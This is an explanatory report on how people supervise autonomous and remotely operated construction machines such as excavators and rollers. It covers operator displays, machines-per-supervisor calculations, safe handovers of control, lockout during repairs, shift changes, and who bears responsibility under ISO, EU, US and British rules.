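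Ordinary equipment produced these worthwhile gains, but a gap of 40% remains. Moteki, Hashimoto and Kajita concluded that something besides the view and the controls must be slowing people down. The hydraulic and radio lag that the Docomo engineers measured is an obvious candidate.

More cameras also put more load on the network. Nakajima and colleagues (2025) say in *無線ネットワークを用いた建機の効率的な遠隔制御に向けた超低遅延映像伝送技術* that a remotely controlled machine needs about four cameras to cover the front, both sides and the rear. They warn that delayed or damaged video can slow the work. If a supplier adds cameras without enough bandwidth, the operator may get a wider view, but the video may arrive later.

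Letting people look around naturally seems to help as well. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), people wearing a headset drove an inspection robot and turned its camera either by moving their heads or with a joystick. With head control, they felt more present and found the system easier to use. Hashimoto and colleagues found no gain from a headset over monitors, but their headset showed the same three fixed pictures as the monitors. The benefit may come from looking around rather than from the headset itself. Neither result justifies making a supervisor wear a headset all day, since anyone watching several machines also needs to see the other screens.

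Another approach is to build a three-dimensional model of the surroundings, so that an operator can view them from places where there is no camera. Kim and colleagues did this for their ceiling-drilling robot. The model handles moving objects, but they tested the robot's parts separately and have not reported whether the model makes operators faster or safer.

The operator can also hand part of the job to the machine. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which ten beginners used a two-armed robot for façade work. In the drilling task, they reported a much lower workload when the robot did the precise movements than when they controlled everything. The fully automatic version did best in good conditions, but shared control coped better with disturbances the program couldn't correct. This suggests that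 when an excavator halts, the supervisor should point to where the bucket needs to go and let the software move it there, if the software can still do that safely.

### What the screen should show

A remote operator's screen must give a detailed picture of one machine with little delay, while a supervisor's screen must show which machine to look at and what is happening there. Five items cover most of what a supervisor needs. They are based on the three levels of situational awareness and the list of machine states that MLIT wants status lights to show, rather than on a trial with construction supervisors.

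| Item | Example | Level of awareness | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | "Excavator 2: remote, controlled by Sato" | Perception | Two people each think the other is in control |
| People nearby | A dot on a site plan, with the swing circle drawn around the machine | Perception | The supervisor restarts a machine beside a mechanic |
| Link quality | "Picture 0.4 s old" | Understanding | The supervisor trusts a picture that is out of date |
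| Reason for a stop | "Left camera dirty" | Understanding | The supervisor treats a real hazard as a false alarm |
| Next action | "Swings left to truck in 6 s" | Anticipation | The supervisor reacts to movements instead of preventing them |

The levels overlap a little. A supervisor perceives a dot, but seeing it inside the swing circle also helps them understand that the person it represents is in danger.

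The age of the video picture is a more useful measure of link quality than signal bars. An excavator slewing at ten revolutions a minute turns 30 degrees in half a second, so a picture that old can show the bucket over the truck when it is already over the footpath. The supervisor also needs to know whether a stop command will get through. Good video doesn't prove that it will, because commands and video may use separate links.

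Showing the supervisor why a machine stopped probably saves the most time. If the screen shows only "stopped", the supervisor has to search four camera views and perhaps phone someone on the site. A supervisor who reads "person behind left track" knows to wait, and one who reads "position signal lost" knows to check the antenna. The software can get the reason wrong, for example by reporting a dirty lens when the dark patch is somebody's jacket, so the supervisor also needs the picture from the moment of the stop.

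A supervisor can't watch everything directly. Six machines with four cameras each produce 24 pictures. At two seconds a picture, checking them all takes 48 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres a second to cover 77 metres. Someone could reach a machine's bucket between two looks at the same camera. The machines therefore have to detect people themselves, and the screen should bring the relevant picture forward when they do.

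A well-designed display can help people divide their attention among several robots. *HORUS* (2025) describes a mixed-reality display for managing a team of mobile robots. In a search task, people using it sent the robots to different areas, while people without it often concentrated on one robot at a time. Overall workload was about the same in both cases (2.4 and 2.5 on a five-point scale). Users of the display were less frustrated but rated the mental demand higher, at 3.1 compared with 2.5.

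The Endsley and Kiris result suggests giving supervisors decisions to make, which a tidy screen tends to leave out. Supervisors could choose the order of the trucks, approve each new cut, or predict a machine's finish time before the screen shows it. These tasks would keep them working with the information during quiet spells. But approval can become a reflex if the software's plan is always right, so choosing between two workable plans is probably better than clicking "OK" on one.

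### How many machines per person

Researchers who study teams of robots call the number that one person can manage "fan-out". Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in the United States, helped to introduce the idea in the early 2000s. In its simplest form:

machines per person = unattended time / attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long a machine runs before it needs help, and attention time is how long the help takes. If an excavator runs for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, the supervisor has 20 minutes free in each 24-minute cycle. That is enough to help five other machines for four minutes each, so the fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, is 20/4 + 1 = 6.

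Six machines is the upper limit, because the supervisor then spends all 24 minutes helping and has no time to watch. If two machines stop at once, one also has to wait. Assuming random timing, as is usual, a standard queueing formula gives about four of the six machines working at any moment, compared with five if they stop in perfect rotation.

The labour ministry's panel would lower the number further. It says a supervisor who takes remote control of one machine can't keep watching the others, and must either hand them to someone else or stop them safely.

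Suppose the supervisor stops them, and every request for help means driving. While the machines are running, each one needs help once every 20 minutes, so *n* machines bring *n* requests. Each request halts the whole group for four minutes. It therefore takes 20 + 4*n* minutes to get 20 minutes of work from every machine, and the group's output, measured in machines that never stop, is:

output = *n* × 20 / (20 + 4*n*)

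Three machines give 60/32, or 1.9, and six give 120/44, or 2.7. The table compares these results with the case where the other machines can keep running, for example because a second person is watching them.

| Machines | Others keep running, requests evenly spaced | Others keep running, requests at random | All stop during each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
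| 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Under the all-stop rule, going from three machines to six adds less than one machine's worth of work. It would take 20 machines to do four machines' worth of work, and no number of machines would do more than five. A contractor who uses the fan-out formula to plan for six excavators per supervisor would get about half the expected output.

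Reducing the need for remote driving helps more. The panel's condition applies when a supervisor switches to remote operation, not when the supervisor checks a camera or approves a new route. If only one request in four needs driving and requests don't overlap, six machines do the work of about 4.1 uninterrupted machines instead of 2.7. If a clear stop message cuts the average request from four minutes to two, they do the work of 3.75, even when all six stop for every request.

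Slow remote driving, by contrast, reduces the number of machines that one supervisor can usefully run. At 45% of the normal work rate, a job that takes two minutes in the cab takes nearly four and a half from the control room. Cameras and levers that make remote operators faster therefore let one supervisor run more machines.

A supervisor who starts driving one machine can avoid stopping the others by passing them to a colleague, but only if a colleague is free. Say two supervisors have three excavators each. When one starts driving, the other has to watch five machines. If every request meant driving, each supervisor would be driving about half the time, and both would be driving at once roughly a quarter of the time. They would then have to stop the other four machines or call a third person. A single spare supervisor shared by several teams would probably work better, as long as that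 person already knew the state of each site.

Better software would increase the number of machines the formula allows per supervisor, but it would also bring back Bainbridge's problem. In the example with six machines and a stop for every request, the supervisor gets a request about every seven minutes. If each machine needed help only once in eight hours of running, the six machines would make 5.7 requests in eight hours, and the supervisor would wait about 84 minutes between them. That is nearly three times the half-hour for which people can watch effectively. The formula gives only the number of machines that a person can keep busy, which is different from the number that a person can watch safely.

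### Ratios in use

The clearest published ratio is one supervising operator to three rollers on a runway in Puerto Rico, which Raczon reported in September 2026. Compaction is one of the easier jobs to automate. If each roller ran for two hours between requests to the operator, and each request took four minutes, three rollers would do the work of about 2.7 even if all three stopped for every request. The two-hour interval is a guess.

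Japanese dam projects have larger groups of machines. With the 20 or so that BTW Media counted at Naruse, four supervisors would have about five each, and two would have about ten. Either ratio would be hard to copy on an ordinary site, because a supervisor at a dam mostly watches the work, while one on a housing site would also have to watch for people.

MLIT wants one operator to manage the movements of several machines as part of its plan to cut labour on construction sites by 30% by 2040. The labour ministry's panel accepts that one person may monitor several autonomous machines, but it sets no number and says the limit should depend on the type of machine and the risk. That seems right, since supervising three rollers on an empty runway is very different from supervising three excavators among pipe crews. But it doesn't yet give contractors much help in working out what is allowed.

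For remote operation, the panel proposes a strict limit of one machine per person. It reasons that a remote driver has to pay continuous attention, make judgements and work the controls, just as a driver in the cab does, and nobody can drive two excavators at once from the cab. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) offers some support. In that experiment, 16 people moved a robot arm, in some sessions while also monitoring something else. The extra monitoring slowed them more on average when they steered by joystick than when they looked at targets and let the software move the arm. They also rated the workload higher with the joystick, at 32.5 compared with 18.3.

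In a 2025 article in JCMA's journal, the contractor Obayashi gave one operator remotely controlling several machines as an example of how robots could help a shrinking workforce maintain infrastructure. The panel's limit of one machine per person rules this out if the operator is actually driving. Adding automatic functions doesn't lift the limit if the operator keeps control throughout and can step in immediately, because the panel still counts the machine as remotely operated, with driver assistance. To get more machines per person, a supplier has to build ones that work in autonomous mode.

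Remote operation can still save labour by cutting travel. In a presentation published by MLIT, Miyagawa Kogyo, a contractor building a sediment-control dam in Hiroshima, describes a small indoor cockpit that reproduces the machine's vibration and tilt and can switch between sites. An operator with two hours of digging at each of three sites could do it all in one day from the cockpit, driving one excavator at a time.

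## How does control pass safely between machine and person?

A supervisor who frees a stuck excavator by driving it takes control from the machine and returns control to it a few minutes later. During either transfer, two people may both think they are in control, or nobody may be in control. Control also changes hands when a driver climbs into the cab and when one supervisor relieves another.

| Handover | Example | How it could injure someone |
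|---|---|---|
| Machine to remote operator | The bucket catches on something the software can't dig out | The operator moves the machine without seeing a person beside it |
| Machine to a person in the cab | A driver gets in to finish a corner by hand | The machine moves while the driver is climbing over the tracks |
| Person back to machine | Digging resumes after a stop | Someone who walked in during the stop is still there |
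| One supervisor to the next | The night shift arrives | The new supervisor restarts a machine that a mechanic is repairing |

### A blocked excavator, step by step

Suppose an excavator is digging a trench in autonomous mode and its bucket catches on a buried concrete slab. The digging stalls, so the software stops the machine and sends a request for help.

If the excavator's software has only paused, a labourer who drags a broken piece of slab aside may remove the reason for the pause, and the bucket will start moving next to him. The request for help should therefore put the excavator into what ISO calls a halted state, in which all motion has stopped and the machine can't resume until an operator acts. ISO already requires this for an all-stop or a remote stop.

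The supervisor then checks the scene, because with three excavators on the screen it is easy to open the controls of the wrong one and move a bucket that someone is standing under. A clear machine name on the control screen helps, as does asking someone on the ground by radio what is beside the excavator. If the answer doesn't match the picture, the supervisor has the wrong machine or an old picture. The supervisor also has to hand the other two excavators to a colleague or stop them.

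Next, the supervisor takes remote control. The labour ministry's panel wants suppliers to treat autonomous and remote operation as separate modes. A person must switch between them by an explicit action while the machine is in a safe state, and the current mode must be visible from outside the machine. A working paper for the panel gives being stationary as an example of a safe state. These conditions rule out a design in which moving a lever is enough to take over, because someone could then swing the arm by accidentally bumping the lever.

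A lever that is off centre when control switches could do the same. A supplier can prevent this by blocking the switch until every lever is in neutral. The Japan Crane Association told the panel about a related measure for tower cranes, in which coloured lamps on the remote desk show which lever position is engaged.

Once a person takes over, the panel counts the machine as remotely operated. In mixed work, the automatic stop for people is essential in autonomous mode, but the working paper lists it only as an optional aid for remote operation. A labourer who has seen the excavator stop for her all morning could therefore lose that protection when the supervisor takes the controls, and a change of light on the machine might be her only sign of this. It would be safer for the supplier to leave the automatic stop on in remote mode.

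If the radio link drops while the operator is lifting the slab, MLIT's rules require the excavator to stop and hold its brakes. When the link returns, someone has to check the surroundings before releasing the machine. Without that check, the excavator could move according to whatever position the levers were in when the signal came back, perhaps after the crew had walked up to see what was wrong.

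After the operator has put the slab down and lowered the bucket, the person on the ground should confirm by radio that nobody has come near, because the cameras may not cover the ground behind the counterweight. According to the panel's report, Japan's guideline for farm robots similarly requires the user to remove the cause of a stop and check the surroundings before the robot resumes.

The excavator needs checking too. The working paper calls for a self-test of the sensors and controls during recovery, and a check that the whole system works together again. The remote digging has also changed the trench, so the machine should scan the ground again before resuming its old plan.

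Last, the supervisor returns the excavator to autonomous mode. A supervisor who wrongly believes this has happened may turn to another screen and leave the machine in remote mode with nobody driving it. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the same sequence for road vehicles, based on interviews with experts. One expert stressed that the vehicle must signal to the remote operator when self-driving is available again. The operator then keeps watching until both sides disconnect. For an excavator, that could mean watching the first full loading cycle.

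This check is easy to do properly once a day, but some jobs need it far more often. MLIT reports that on a beach at Komatsu in Japan, one person loaded an autonomous carrier with a remotely operated excavator and then told the carrier to leave. The crew fell slightly short of its target of about 200 cubic metres a day. Assuming five cubic metres per load, the operator would have sent the carrier off nearly 40 times a day. An operator is unlikely to look carefully around an empty beach that often, so the carrier's own detection has to protect people.

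### How long a takeover takes

Experiments on construction machines have mostly measured how well people drive remotely once they have control, not how long they need to get ready. They do suggest that too much hurry is harmful. When 31 people drove a virtual excavator remotely under four levels of time pressure, moderate pressure improved their work, but excessive pressure overloaded them, so they understood their surroundings less well and made more errors. A supervisor who can see six trucks queuing behind a halted excavator may well be under too much pressure.

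*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a good way to study the decision to step in. Remote operators with different levels of expertise supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explores a tunnel, and each may intervene once per mission. Until then, the robot's movements are a recording, so every operator sees the same behaviour. The researchers record when each operator intervenes and where they send the robot, then simulate what happens next. They also ask whether novices prefer a robot that requests help to one they have to watch for trouble. An excavator supplier could run the same experiment with recordings of its own machines getting stuck.

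Clear information about a machine's state might also prevent unnecessary takeovers. When researchers removed a visual alert from the display of people supervising automated road vehicles, those people were more likely to intervene, perhaps because they had no reassurance that they could leave the vehicle alone. The researchers had expected them to miss more occasions to intervene. Each needless takeover of an excavator adds two handovers that could go wrong, one to the person and one back to the machine.

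The best timing data come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these cars and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. Takeover time averaged 2.7 seconds across 520 cases from earlier research, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. It averaged only 1.1 seconds in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers.

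A minority of drivers take much longer than these averages. Suppose takeover times follow a typical skewed curve (a lognormal distribution) with an average of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of two seconds. The standard deviation is a guess. More than a third of drivers would then need longer than the average, and one in 20 would need more than 6.4 seconds. A warning timed for the average driver would leave many people without enough time.

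Longer warnings help drivers take over from a car, but only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that drivers given very short warnings respond quickly but badly and tend to overreact. With more time, they take over more steadily and have fewer accidents, until extra seconds stop making a difference. If a request comes much too early, drivers may treat it as a false alarm. The review therefore suggests that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. It proposes a curve with the best results at a medium length of warning, but the curve is qualitative, so designers can't get a number of seconds from it.

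A supervisor of construction machines probably needs much longer to take over than a driver in the seat. Mutzenich's (2022) thesis on how long remote operators of road vehicles take to build situational awareness starts from the premise that they will inevitably have less of it than someone in the vehicle. Looking at four camera views for two seconds each takes eight seconds, and reading the reason for the stop and calling someone on the ground could easily bring the total to a minute.

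### When stopping is enough

A car at 100 km/h covers 1.7 kilometres in a minute, so it can't keep going while a remote operator works out what is happening. Stopping in a fast lane may be just as dangerous. A roller at 6 km/h can stop within a few metres, usually on ground where no traffic is coming up behind, so its software can stop the machine first and then request help. The supervisor then has no deadline for responding, though a slow response delays the contractor's work.

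This only works if the stopped machine is safe. ISO defines a "safe state" as a condition in which the risk of a harmful event is acceptable, whether the machine is running or shut down, so a stopped machine is not necessarily in a safe state.

For example, suppose an excavator is lowering a pipe to a crew on a three-metre sling. If the arm stops dead while moving the pipe sideways at one metre a second, the pipe swings about 55 centimetres each way, which is a lot in a trench with people in it. Slowing the arm evenly over about 3.5 seconds, the time of one full swing, would leave the pipe hanging almost still. But the pipe would travel another 1.7 metres before it stopped, so this method wouldn't work if the arm had to stop for a person in its path.

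After the stop, the pipe is still in the air and someone has to bring it down. Crane users already plan for this. According to the hearings in the panel's report, the crane association's guideline gives the example of an operator boarding the tower crane after an emergency stop and moving the load to a safe place. The contractors' federation also wants cranes that can move themselves to a safe position, and wants a designated person on site to be authorised to act when no licensed operator is there. For pipe-laying, the simplest rule is not to start a lift unless someone on site could finish it from the cab. If a lift stops and the nearest qualified driver is forty minutes away, the crew has to stay out of the trench for at least that long.

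Slopes are the other exception, because a roller can still slide on slippery ground with its brakes locked. If a smooth drum on wet clay has a friction coefficient of 0.3, which is a guess, a roller travelling downhill at 6 km/h would slide 1.2 metres after its brakes locked on a 10-degree slope and 4.6 metres on a 15-degree slope. On a 17-degree slope it would not stop. Cutting the engine or calling the supervisor would not prevent this, so the limits on where the roller may work in wet weather have to be set beforehand.

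In some places, moving away is safer than stopping. An excavator that stops on the edge of a cracking trench keeps its weight on the edge until someone moves it. According to the panel's report, driverless timber carriers developed in Japan can return when the route ahead is impassable. An excavator could similarly back away over ground it has just crossed if the link is working and its sensors show that the way is clear. Otherwise, it has to stay where it is, and people have to keep away from it.

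A supplier can also plan the handover for a moment when little can go wrong. In automated container ports, the crane slows just before it reaches a container or its slot, and an operator takes control for the landing. An excavator approaching a known buried pipe could stop two metres short and wait for a person. This is better than digging on until the software gets into difficulty, because the operator takes over a stationary machine with its bucket clear of the pipe.

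### Climbing into the cab

Sometimes remote control isn't enough and a driver has to get in. The driver walks through the machine's swing circle and climbs over its tracks, so nobody elsewhere should be able to move it during that time. In ISO's approach mode, only someone on board can restart the machine, whereas the supervisor could restart a halted machine from another building. The driver should wait at the edge of the working area until the machine shows that it is in approach mode.

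When a driver is in the cab, the danger is that the driver and the software control the machine at the same time. The contractors' federation told the panel that some systems act directly on the machine's existing hydraulics. In that case, the levers and the computer could both send oil to the same cylinder. MLIT recommends that suppliers and contractors consider a switch on the machine that lets it run in either autonomous or on-board mode, but not both at once. A driver can also check a physical switch more easily than a menu setting, which someone in the office might change.

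MLIT's rule that starting the engine must not set a machine moving also matters for handovers. Suppose an excavator stops halfway through a trench in the evening, and a mechanic starts its engine the next morning to warm up the hydraulic oil. Without this rule, the arm could resume digging while the mechanic is standing on the track. Japan's inspection of farm robots similarly checks that a robot is in manual mode and can't drive itself right after its engine starts or after a system fault.

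Getting out of the machine is harder to organise than getting in. If the switch is in the cab, the driver has to select autonomous mode and then climb down from a machine that can move. The switch should therefore only make autonomous mode available, and the excavator should start only when the driver has left the area and told the supervisor, who then releases it. MLIT requires contractors to decide the procedure for entering and leaving an unmanned area. Its examples are where the driver switches to autonomous mode and what to check before starting, such as the accuracy of the satellite position. MLIT reports that the crew on a road project in Okayama started its autonomous roller only after confirming a good satellite fix.

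### Going in to repair a machine

Repairs bring people closer to the machine and keep them there longer. It is worth having a supervisor try to diagnose and clear a fault remotely first, so that fewer repairs require anyone to go in.

When someone has to go in, one person should give permission. MLIT requires the contractor to have a procedure for each type of machine and fault, and to teach those involved the rules for emergency entry, but it doesn't specify who must authorise an entry. The supervisor is the natural choice, because they can stop the machines and see which ones are running. But they may authorise one mechanic without knowing that a second has gone along to hold the torch. If each person takes a numbered tag from a board on the way in and hangs it back up on the way out, the supervisor can tell how many people are still inside.

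The supervisor also has to decide which machines to stop. Crews already halt all the unmanned machines in a group, and the contractors' federation told the panel that crews switch off the engine of a machine working alone before they approach it. The working paper would also let the system stop nearby machines that aren't autonomous. That matters on an ordinary site, where a dump truck with a driver could reverse into a mechanic lying under a halted excavator. A sensible minimum is to stop every machine that could reach the mechanic or the mechanic's route in, including any that could slide there.

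A stopped machine may still be unsafe to work on. Before a repair, mechanics carry out a lockout, in which they cut off every source of energy and padlock the controls in that position. On an excavator, they lower the bucket to the ground so the boom can't fall, switch off the engine and release the pressure left in the hydraulic system. Then they turn off the battery isolator, lock it, attach a tag with a name on it, and try to start the machine to confirm that it can't. If two mechanics are working, each fits their own lock and keeps its key. A retrofitted excavator may have a separate power supply for its computer, which needs isolating too.

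The useful difference between these states is who, or what, can set the machine moving again.

| State | What can restart the machine | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | Its own software | Stay outside its reach |
| Halted | An operator, possibly in another building | Look at it from outside its reach |
| Approach mode | Someone on board | Walk up to it or climb in |
| Locked out | Whoever holds the key | Repair it |

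The table shows the general principle, but each job still needs its own assessment. For example, approach mode may be enough for wiping a lens that someone can reach from the ground, but not for lying under a raised boom, because a failed hose could let the boom drop without any command.

An emergency stop button is a poor substitute for a lock, because a colleague who wants to restart the machine may reset the button. Contractors know this from working with cranes, and the federation's list for the panel includes physical lockout and tagout for emergencies at sites where no qualified operator is present.

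Lockout can't cover the whole repair because a technician needs the computer on to find a faulty sensor and the engine running to test a valve. During these tests, one person beside the machine should have sole control, everyone else should stand clear, and the software should limit the machine to slow movements. MLIT also recommends that a remote control unit have its own engine switch and emergency stop, and that contractors prepare for abnormal movements while people are dealing with a fault.

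### When the supervisors change

A shift can end while a mechanic is still working inside a machine. Suppose the day supervisor stops an excavator at 5:40 so that a mechanic can change a hydraulic hose, then leaves at six. The night supervisor sees a stopped machine, an empty cab and a row of waiting trucks, and has an obvious reason to restart the excavator.

A mistake of this kind led to the 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. The night crew started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance, because the paperwork about the valve hadn't reached them. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died.

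The mechanic's padlock is the strongest protection because it works even if the supervisors don't talk to each other. Approach mode also gives some protection. A machine that is only halted is the least safe, since the night supervisor is allowed to release it and may not know why it stopped.

Supervisors need to talk before one hands control to another. For each machine, the outgoing supervisor should say what mode it is in, why it last stopped and who is near it, while both look at the same screen. The incoming supervisor also needs to know how the machine has been behaving. If an excavator has stopped nine times that day for a patch of dark clay, the night supervisor will probably expect a tenth stop to be false too, but should know that a person in dark clothing might look the same. Operators of automated loaders in mines rely on both system alerts and what colleagues tell them, and the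 quality of their handovers varies.

The system can supply part of this information. The panel's working paper calls for logs of the operation of each machine and the whole system, and the software could turn these into a list of halted machines, with the reasons and the names of anyone still inside. The software shouldn't let the incoming supervisor release a machine until they have opened its entry in the list. The outgoing supervisor should then hand over one machine at a time, and the incoming supervisor should confirm each transfer, so that each machine always has exactly one supervisor.

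Overlapping the supervisors' shifts by ten minutes twice a day adds about 83 hours of pay over 250 working days. Halting a group of six machines during the changeover instead would lose one machine-hour each time. The overlap is probably cheaper, because an hour of excavator downtime costs more than ten minutes of a supervisor's time. Halting the machines is better when the site has changed a lot that day or when the two supervisors can't be in the same room.

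## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

If a supervisor releases the wrong machine at a shift change and someone is injured, the supervisor made the last mistake, but other firms may have made earlier ones. Safety law usually divides duties among the firms involved, although legislators wrote much of it for machines with drivers.

Suppose a start-up fits an autonomy kit to a roller that belongs to a rental firm. A compaction subcontractor rents the roller, and one of its employees supervises it and two others from a tablet. One evening a truck clips the roller's sensor mast and turns it a few degrees. The next morning the main contractor moves a footpath so that it crosses the road base, and tells the pipe crew but not the supervisor. A labourer from the pipe-laying firm takes the new path. The roller miscalculates his position, brakes too late and crushes his foot.

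| Who | What they could have done |
|---|---|
| Maker of the roller | Publish how fast the brakes act, so that the start-up can calculate the stopping distance |
| Start-up | Make the software refuse to run when a sensor is out of line |
| Rental firm | Inspect the roller before hiring it out and pass on the start-up's instructions |
| Compaction subcontractor | Check the sensors every morning and train the supervisor |
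| Main contractor | Tell everyone before moving the footpath |
| Pipe-laying firm | Warn its labourer that the rollers have no drivers |
| Supervisor | Look over the whole working area before starting the roller |

Several of these steps would have prevented the injury on their own, so an investigator is unlikely to find only one party at fault. How much responsibility each firm bears depends on the country.

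### What ISO 17757 can bind

ISO 17757 gives the most detailed account of what the start-up should have built. According to ISO, which confirmed the 2019 edition in 2024, the standard covers autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, including their software and supporting systems, over their whole life. It does not cover ordinary machine hazards or remote control, which other standards address (ISO 15817 for remote control). It also excludes single automated functions such as grade control, unless they are part of an autonomous system. Its principles can apply to other machines, so the maker of a ceiling-drilling robot could use them.

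The standard is voluntary, so it binds a company only if a law or contract requires it. The subcontractor could require compliance in one sentence of the rental agreement, but would then need someone who can check it. The start-up that EU-OSHA studied took account of the applicable American guidance and industry standards, and wanted to follow ISO's as well. That is a good sign, but the company could reverse this choice.

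Japan's equipment makers told the labour ministry's panel that ISO is revising ISO 12100, its general standard on machine safety, and that revising the standards for particular machines will take several more years.

### The European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026, but that date still stood in August, according to *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The regulation governs the machines that firms sell or put into service. It lets member states set their own rules to protect the people who use those machines, so national law governs the footpath in the example.

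The start-up's position depends on whether its kit is a "substantial modification". Nemko Digital, which advises firms on compliance, explains that whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a full safety assessment and a new CE marking, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU law. The regulation's own definition has three parts:

- The original maker did not foresee or plan the change.
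- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- Dealing with that risk takes either protective devices that alter the existing safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength.

A kit that removes the driver and connects a person detector to the brakes probably meets all three parts. The first part could be disputed, because Dynapac sells rollers that can take Bluelight's kit and so has arguably foreseen the change, which would leave more of the responsibility with Dynapac. The start-up might still be responsible for the detector, because software sold separately to perform a safety function can itself be a "safety component". A contractor that builds a kit for its own rollers also counts as a manufacturer.

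The regulation allows autonomous mobile machines either to be separated from people or to share ground with them. A machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. Japan's fenced dams and Bedrock's excavators could each qualify in principle. The machine's instructions must also describe its intended working areas and danger zones.

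The rules on supervision are stricter. If an autonomous machine needs a supervisory function, it must not be able to run while that function is inactive. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and warn of dangerous situations. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen. The maker must build in these limits, so in the example an investigator would ask both why the supervisor pressed the button and why the tablet let them start the roller without a view of the new footpath.

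Someone who uses the tablet to steer a stuck roller out of soft ground goes beyond those orders and looks more like a "driver", a term the regulation applies to people using remote control. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if a regular confirmation signal does not arrive in time.

Some provisions still assume that a person is driving the machine. For example, a machine that constantly moves back and forth along one line must signal its movements or otherwise protect people if the driver can't directly see the ground behind it. Rollers move this way, and although an autonomous roller has no driver whose view could be blocked, a cautious supplier would still fit the signal.

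### When the detector is AI

The July amendment concerns machines that use AI for safety. Without it, a start-up would have had to satisfy the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act separately. The European Commission must now add the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. Makers may therefore have no AI requirements written for machines during the new regulation's first 18 months. In the meantime, they can rely on standards made for the AI Act, once those exist.

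The coming requirements include risk management, rules on training data and the reporting of serious incidents. Incident reports would be especially useful, since official injury tables don't show what was controlling a machine. According to the Department for the Economy, the requirements will apply only if the AI performs a safety function and the machine belongs to a category for which the regulation provides outside assessment, even if the maker can avoid that assessment by following approved standards. The British government expects few machines to meet both conditions for now.

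The regulation requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The roller's person detector clearly performs a safety function, but it is harder to say whether its behaviour is self-evolving. A detector that keeps learning on site would seem to qualify. One that the start-up trains at its headquarters and then freezes might not, even though it can overlook a crouching labourer just as easily. If makers read the requirement narrowly, the component that is hardest to certify could avoid outside assessment.

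Machine makers have also asked for more time on cybersecurity. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), which the European machine-tool association published with other industry bodies, asks the Commission to delay those provisions until December 2027, when they would line up with the EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act. The makers argue that small firms can't find enough experts to comply with the two laws separately. Their concern about paperwork is fair, but a radio-controlled roller needs protection from intruders as soon as it is in use, so a contractor should ask about that protection without waiting for the law.

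### The United States

No federal rule deals specifically with autonomous construction machines. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, states on its *Robotics* page that it has no specific standards for the robotics industry. It lists voluntary standards there, mostly for industrial robots, and notes that they are not OSHA regulations. OSHA's technical manual gives separate advice for robot makers, for integrators, and for operators and maintenance workers. The roller case needs roughly this division, but the manual is also about industrial robots.

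The construction rules for earthmoving equipment apply to machines by type. ChanRobles' copy of *29 C.F.R. Subpart O* lists scrapers, loaders, bulldozers, off-highway trucks, graders and similar equipment. Under the section, OSHA is holding back specific rules for compactors until others finish standards that were then in development, a wait that has lasted decades. Equipment under the section must also have seat belts, so a bulldozer needs one even if it has no driver.

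The section requires rollers and other machines that work in both directions to have a horn. If the view to the rear is obstructed, a compactor may reverse only with an alarm sounding or with an employee signalling that the way is clear. An autonomous roller can easily sound an alarm, but it can rely on the employee only if it recognises the signal. The rule does not specify how well a machine must detect people.

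Where no standard fits, OSHA can use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The trade magazine Control Design wrote in 2016 that OSHA can issue a citation only if a standard or the clause applies, the employer violated it, and an employee was exposed to a hazard. A voluntary standard such as ISO 17757 can help to show that an industry recognises a hazard, so OSHA might use it as evidence against a firm that ignored it.

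The clause protects only an employer's own employees, which is a serious limit on construction sites. The injured labourer works for the pipe-laying firm, so that firm is the most natural target for a citation, although it probably knew less about the roller than anyone else involved. OSHA could normally cite the compaction subcontractor under the clause only if the subcontractor's own employees were exposed to the hazard, and the start-up only if it had technicians on the ground. Under specific standards, OSHA can also cite firms that created a hazard or controlled the site. Without a standard for autonomous machines, OSHA can therefore hold fewer firms to account, and the details of what they must do remain vague.

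States that run their own OSHA-approved programmes may set stricter rules. The labourer could also sue the start-up over a defective product, although workers' compensation law generally stops employees from suing their own employers over workplace injuries.

### Britain

Britain has no regulations dedicated to robots or autonomous systems either, according to slides from the SafeCRobot project (2023). General law covers the roller. HSE's *Review of key machinery safety standards and guidance* describes two sets of regulations, one for the supply of machinery and one for its use at work. The supply regulations would apply to the start-up. The use regulations require an employer to provide equipment that is safe, suitable and maintained, so renting the roller doesn't excuse the subcontractor from checking its sensor mast. HSE's *Mobile work equipment* adds that mobile equipment needs features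 to protect people from being crushed.

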